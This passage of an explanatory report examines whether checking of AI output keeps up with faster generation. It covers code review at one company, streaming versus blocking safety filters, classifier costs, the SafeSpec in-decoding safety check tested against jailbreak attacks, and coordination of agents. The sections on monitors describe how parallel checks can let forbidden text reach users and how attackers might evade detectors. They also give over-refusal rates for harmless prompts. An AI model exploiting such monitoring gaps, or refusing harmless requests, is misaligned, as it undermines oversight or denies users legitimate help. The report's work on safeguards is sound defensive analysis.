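Exact acceleration leaves the error rate per answer the same, but it can raise the share of tasks that succeed because more of the right answers arrive in time. An approximation can also raise that share, even if it lowers accuracy per answer, as 8-bit arithmetic did in Street Fighter.

When a delay does no harm, the slower and more accurate option is better. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a simulated smartphone where time passes while the agents generate their responses. On tasks that required a long series of actions without tight timing, GPT-5 succeeded 69.2% of the time at high reasoning effort and 31.9% at minimal effort. On time-sensitive tasks, such as ordering a cab if nobody replies within three minutes, it did worse at high effort (0%) than at minimal effort (5.2%). When the researchers removed the delay caused by generation,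 GPT-5 at high effort succeeded on 34.4% of the time-sensitive tasks.

The same robot may need both a slow, accurate model and a faster, less accurate one. In *EdgeReasoning*, Kubwimana and Huang (2025) ran models on an Nvidia computer designed for robots and similar machines. On 150 general-knowledge questions, a reasoning model with 14 billion weights got 80.6% right and took an average of 207 seconds per question. An ordinary model with 7 billion weights got 60.8% right and took 0.6 seconds. A household robot could use the slower model to plan the week's meals, but it would need the faster one to avoid a child running across the kitchen.

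## Whether checking keeps pace with generation

Language model output can be wrong, so a person or a program often has to check it before anyone relies on it. If generation gets faster and checking doesn't, more of the output reaches users unchecked, and more errors get through even if the model's error rate stays the same.

### How many errors escape

Suppose a model produces L outputs an hour and a share e of them are wrong. A checker can handle M outputs an hour and catches a share c of the errors in them. If the rest go out unchecked, the number of errors that escape each hour is

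e × (L − c × min(L, M))

Here min(L, M) is the number of outputs checked. The table uses e = 5%, c = 80% and M = 10, and assumes the checker corrects every error it catches.

| Outputs per hour | Errors made | Errors that escape | Share of released outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.6 | 3% |
| 150 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 4.7% |

Doubling output from 10 to 20 an hour doubles the errors made, but six times as many reach users. Each extra output adds 0.01 missed errors an hour while the checker can keep up, and 0.05 beyond that limit, because nobody checks the excess. Faster generation can therefore raise the error rate users see even when the model's own error rate stays at 5%.

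A team facing 20 outputs an hour can instead hold back whatever it hasn't checked. This keeps escaped errors at 0.1 an hour, but the queue grows by ten outputs every hour and the extra speed is wasted. The team can also skim all 20, which lets fewer errors through than checking half of them properly only if the reviewer still catches more than 40% of the errors.

A team that can check only half of its outputs will miss fewer errors if it checks the riskier ones. Suppose it has 20 outputs, half with an error rate of 9% and half with 1%, and a human reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the outputs they check. Checking a random half lets 0.6 errors through on average, while checking the riskier half lets 0.28 through. Adding an automated checker that catches half of all errors before the review would cut the 0.6 to 0.3, as long as the reviewer still catches 80% of the remaining errors in the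 outputs they check. That may be optimistic, since the remaining errors are probably harder to see.

### Twice the code, thinner review

Software companies have already run into this problem. Developers submit proposed changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and the company reached it in about ten months.

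| | Before | April 2026 or latest |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but the number of approvals without any comment doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

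In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By the end of the study, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 at the start, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. At least half of these did get an automated review, but the study didn't measure how many mistakes the automated reviewers caught. Model judges can be lenient. Iyengar found that they accepted about half of the wrong answers to mathematics problems.

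AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues estimate that adopting and using the tools raised a developer's output about 1.5 times. The rest occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI.

### What reversions miss

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly across the company, whereas it should have risen if less careful review had let many more serious mistakes through. Reversions per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but total output per developer rose by a factor of 1.8 in the same estimate. By this measure, the company had more errors per month but fewer per change.

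This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Automated review may have made up for the missing human review, or the new code may have contained fewer mistakes. But reversions are a narrow measure, because developers revert a change only if they notice that it's faulty and decide that removing it is easier than repairing it. A slow leak of customer data, or working code that nobody can maintain, might not lead to a reversion for years. Developers are also less likely to notice faults when fewer of them read the code.

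Growth also makes the share of reverted changes look slightly lower than it is, because changes are usually reverted some time after they are merged. If 2% of changes are reverted a month after merging and volume grows by 10% a month, which is about the company's rate, the reversions in a given month make up only 1.8% of that month's changes.

The number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than the 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been working through a backlog of old faults, or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues couldn't determine the cause without the company's records of reported faults. They did find that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

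AI-written pull requests also spent about 20% more time between the first human review and merging than other changes of the same size by the same author. They went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests that the extra time was spent waiting rather than on rework. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds.

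In open-source software, pull requests with signs of AI use get less human review, mainly because of a few very productive contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted every contributor equally. Among people who run fleets of agents, fewer than 30% of pull requests had a human review. Their rate was already lower than others' in early 2024, at about 50%, so the agents explain only part of the difference. Unfamiliarity with the code doesn't seem to prompt more caution. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI, those who didn't own the code they were changing had their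 work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members.

### More code than releases

Generating code faster does less harm if the extra code never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of saved code changes by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the gain shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% rise in coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. For interactive agents alone, IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

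Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the formula that economists commonly use for this, with equal weight on AI effort A and human effort H, output is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort (A) rises to 2.8 times its old level and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the result is close to the measured growth in releases.

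The two studies describe different responses to the same shortage of human attention. The company let more changes through with less human review, while many GitHub developers wrote code that didn't become a release. Errors in unreleased code don't reach users, but 30% more releases can still mean more than 30% more errors, because each release may contain more new code. If 2.8 times as much code went into 1.3 times as many releases, each release would contain about 2.2 times as much new code. It is unclear how much of the code was discarded, and how much of the delay came from checking rather than from planning or lack of demand. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use didn't rise.

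### Before the user sees it, or just after

Automated safety checks can scan every output, but systems differ in whether the checks finish before the user sees the text. In the default mode described in OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming vs Blocking*, all checks finish before the user sees anything. In streaming mode, the text appears as the model generates it and the checks run in parallel, so the user may briefly see a forbidden passage before the system removes it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a compromise in which the system holds back one chunk at a time, scans it and then releases it.

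Faster generation makes it riskier to run checks in parallel with output. If a check takes half a second, a user sees 25 tokens of a forbidden answer at 50 tokens per second, but 375 tokens at 750 per second, which may be the whole answer. Even a short delay can be too long when an agent is acting, because the agent may delete a file before the check finishes, and the system can't always undo a deletion as it can hide text.

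Faster generation, on the other hand, makes it easier for users to accept waiting for the full check. A 2,500-token answer takes 50 seconds at the slower speed, and few users want to watch an empty screen for that long. At the faster speed, they wait only 3.3 seconds plus the time for the check. An operator can therefore use some of the time saved to check the answer and show only text that has passed.

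Checking in chunks falls between these two, but the checker has to be quick. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of one check every 50 characters. At roughly four characters per token, that is 4 checks a second for a model writing 50 tokens a second, and 60 for one writing 750. If each check takes a tenth of a second and they run one after another, the text can't appear faster than about 125 tokens a second. Checking every 300 characters would raise that limit to about 750, if longer chunks take no longer to check, but the text would arrive in larger pieces.

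### What safety classifiers cost

Checking every token takes much less computing than it used to. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two generations of a system that blocks help with weapons, such as chemical and biological ones. The first generation increased the computing required by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The second increases it by about 1% and refuses 0.05%. In 198,000 attempts to break the second, testers found one serious weakness.

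Most of the saving comes from using the costly check rarely. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an intermediate version in which a small classifier read all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to one three times as expensive. If the large classifier costs 1 per conversation, the pair costs

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

on average, less than half the price of using the large one every time. The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to internal values that the model has already computed while writing. The probe adds almost no work, and it can't fall behind the model because it runs on the same computation.

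These figures give the computing cost relative to a large model, Claude Opus 4. The same outside classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a small, fast model. Public figures for the added waiting time are scarcer. OpenAI and AWS both warn in their guides that full checking increases latency, but neither says by how much.

### A safety check inside decoding

A system can also check each passage before it becomes part of the answer, so that the model never builds on a harmful one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpec*, added such a check to a form of speculative decoding in which the draft model proposes a whole step of reasoning at a time. It works as follows:

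1. The small draft model writes the next step.
2. The large target model reads the step and gives it a quality mark from 0 to 9. During the same pass, a small added network reads the target's internal values and estimates how likely the text is to be safe.
3. If the step is safe and scores 9, the system keeps it. If it is safe but scores lower, the target model writes its own version.
4. If the safety score is below 0.4, the system deletes the step and inserts a reminder to consider whether the text is harmful. The draft model then writes 20 alternatives, and the system keeps the one with the highest safety score.

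Drawing 20 alternatives works because a successful attack makes safe continuations unlikely but rarely impossible. If each alternative has a 10% chance of being safe, at least one of the 20 will be safe about 88% of the time.

The table shows results for Qwen3-32B with a draft model of 1.7 billion weights. The attacks are seven published methods for tricking a model into harmful answers, and the harmless prompts resemble harmful requests.

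| | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Speed on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model alone | 65% | 1% | 1.00× |
| Exact speculative decoding | 65% | 1% | 1.38× |
| Step-by-step drafting, no safety check | 67% | 8% | 2.14× |
| SafeSpec | 7% | 10% | 2.06× |
| Separate guard model checks the finished answer | 2% | 22% | – |

The safety check barely slowed generation on ordinary tasks, because it intervened only about once in 25 prompts. Under attack, it intervened almost four times per prompt, and the system ran at 0.87 times the speed of the target model alone. Even if an operator used the extra speed to serve twice as many requests, and attacks also doubled, 14 attacks would succeed for every 65 that succeeded before.

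Accepting drafted steps based on a quality score is approximate acceleration, so accuracy can change. On a set of graduate-level science questions, SafeSpec scored 52%, compared with 58% for the target model alone. Drafting without the safety check scored 53%, so any real loss comes mainly from how steps are accepted, not from the safety check. Some of the gap may be chance, since exact speculative decoding scored 55% on the same questions even though it can't make a model less accurate on average.

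The guard model stopped more attacks than SafeSpec but refused over twice as many harmless prompts. It had only 0.6 billion weights, and a larger one might have made fewer mistakes. SafeSpec's detector is not very precise either. When Xu and colleagues made the system refuse at the detector's first alarm, it refused 73% of the harmless prompts. That figure seems inconsistent with the paper's average of 0.32 alarms per harmless prompt, which would mean that at most 32% of them set off an alarm. With either figure, SafeSpec's results depend heavily on the second attempt at writing the passage. Xu and colleagues also fixed the seven attacks in advance, and the detector's training data included examples of one of them. An attacker who knew about the detector might succeed more often.

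### Many agents at once

Operators can also increase output by running several agents in parallel, and the agents' errors then meet in the combined result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) works out a simple case. Suppose n agents each handle one part of a task, each makes an error with probability p, and a single surviving error spoils the whole. If the errors are independent, the probability of failure is

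1 − (1 − p)^n

which is never more than n times p. With ten agents and p = 5%, it is 40%. If a coordinator reads every part and catches 80% of the errors, p effectively falls to 1% and the probability of failure to just under 10%.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six task sets, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. The independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their results without comparing them. In the coordinated version, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. All the arrangements had the same total reasoning budget.

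| | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents with a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |

The last column estimates the extra work that failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. People often quote it as if independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes, but they failed only 1.18 times as often as a single agent (63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.4%). Agents with a coordinator failed about 1.01 times as often as a single agent.

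A separate count of factual errors followed a similar pattern. Independent agents made 4.6% more errors than a single agent, while groups that checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer on average. Coordinators were especially good at noticing when an agent forgot something established earlier. Checking also introduced some new failures, such as misunderstood messages. These failures were rare with a single coordinator (1.8%) but more common when the agents also negotiated among themselves (12.4%).

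On average, a coordinator removed the harm from splitting up the work but did not beat a single agent. The results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, where agents can study revenue and costs separately, coordinated agents solved 63.1% of the tasks and a single agent solved 34.9%. In a planning game where each move depends on the one before, coordinated agents solved 28.2% and a single agent solved 56.8%. Checking did not make up for dividing a task that was poorly suited to it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks each, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

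The work of coordination also grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns for n agents with the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. A team 3.3 times as large therefore needs 6.6 times as many turns. Faster generation helps here in a way that it can't help a human reviewer, because the coordinator is a language model too and reads and writes its own messages faster.
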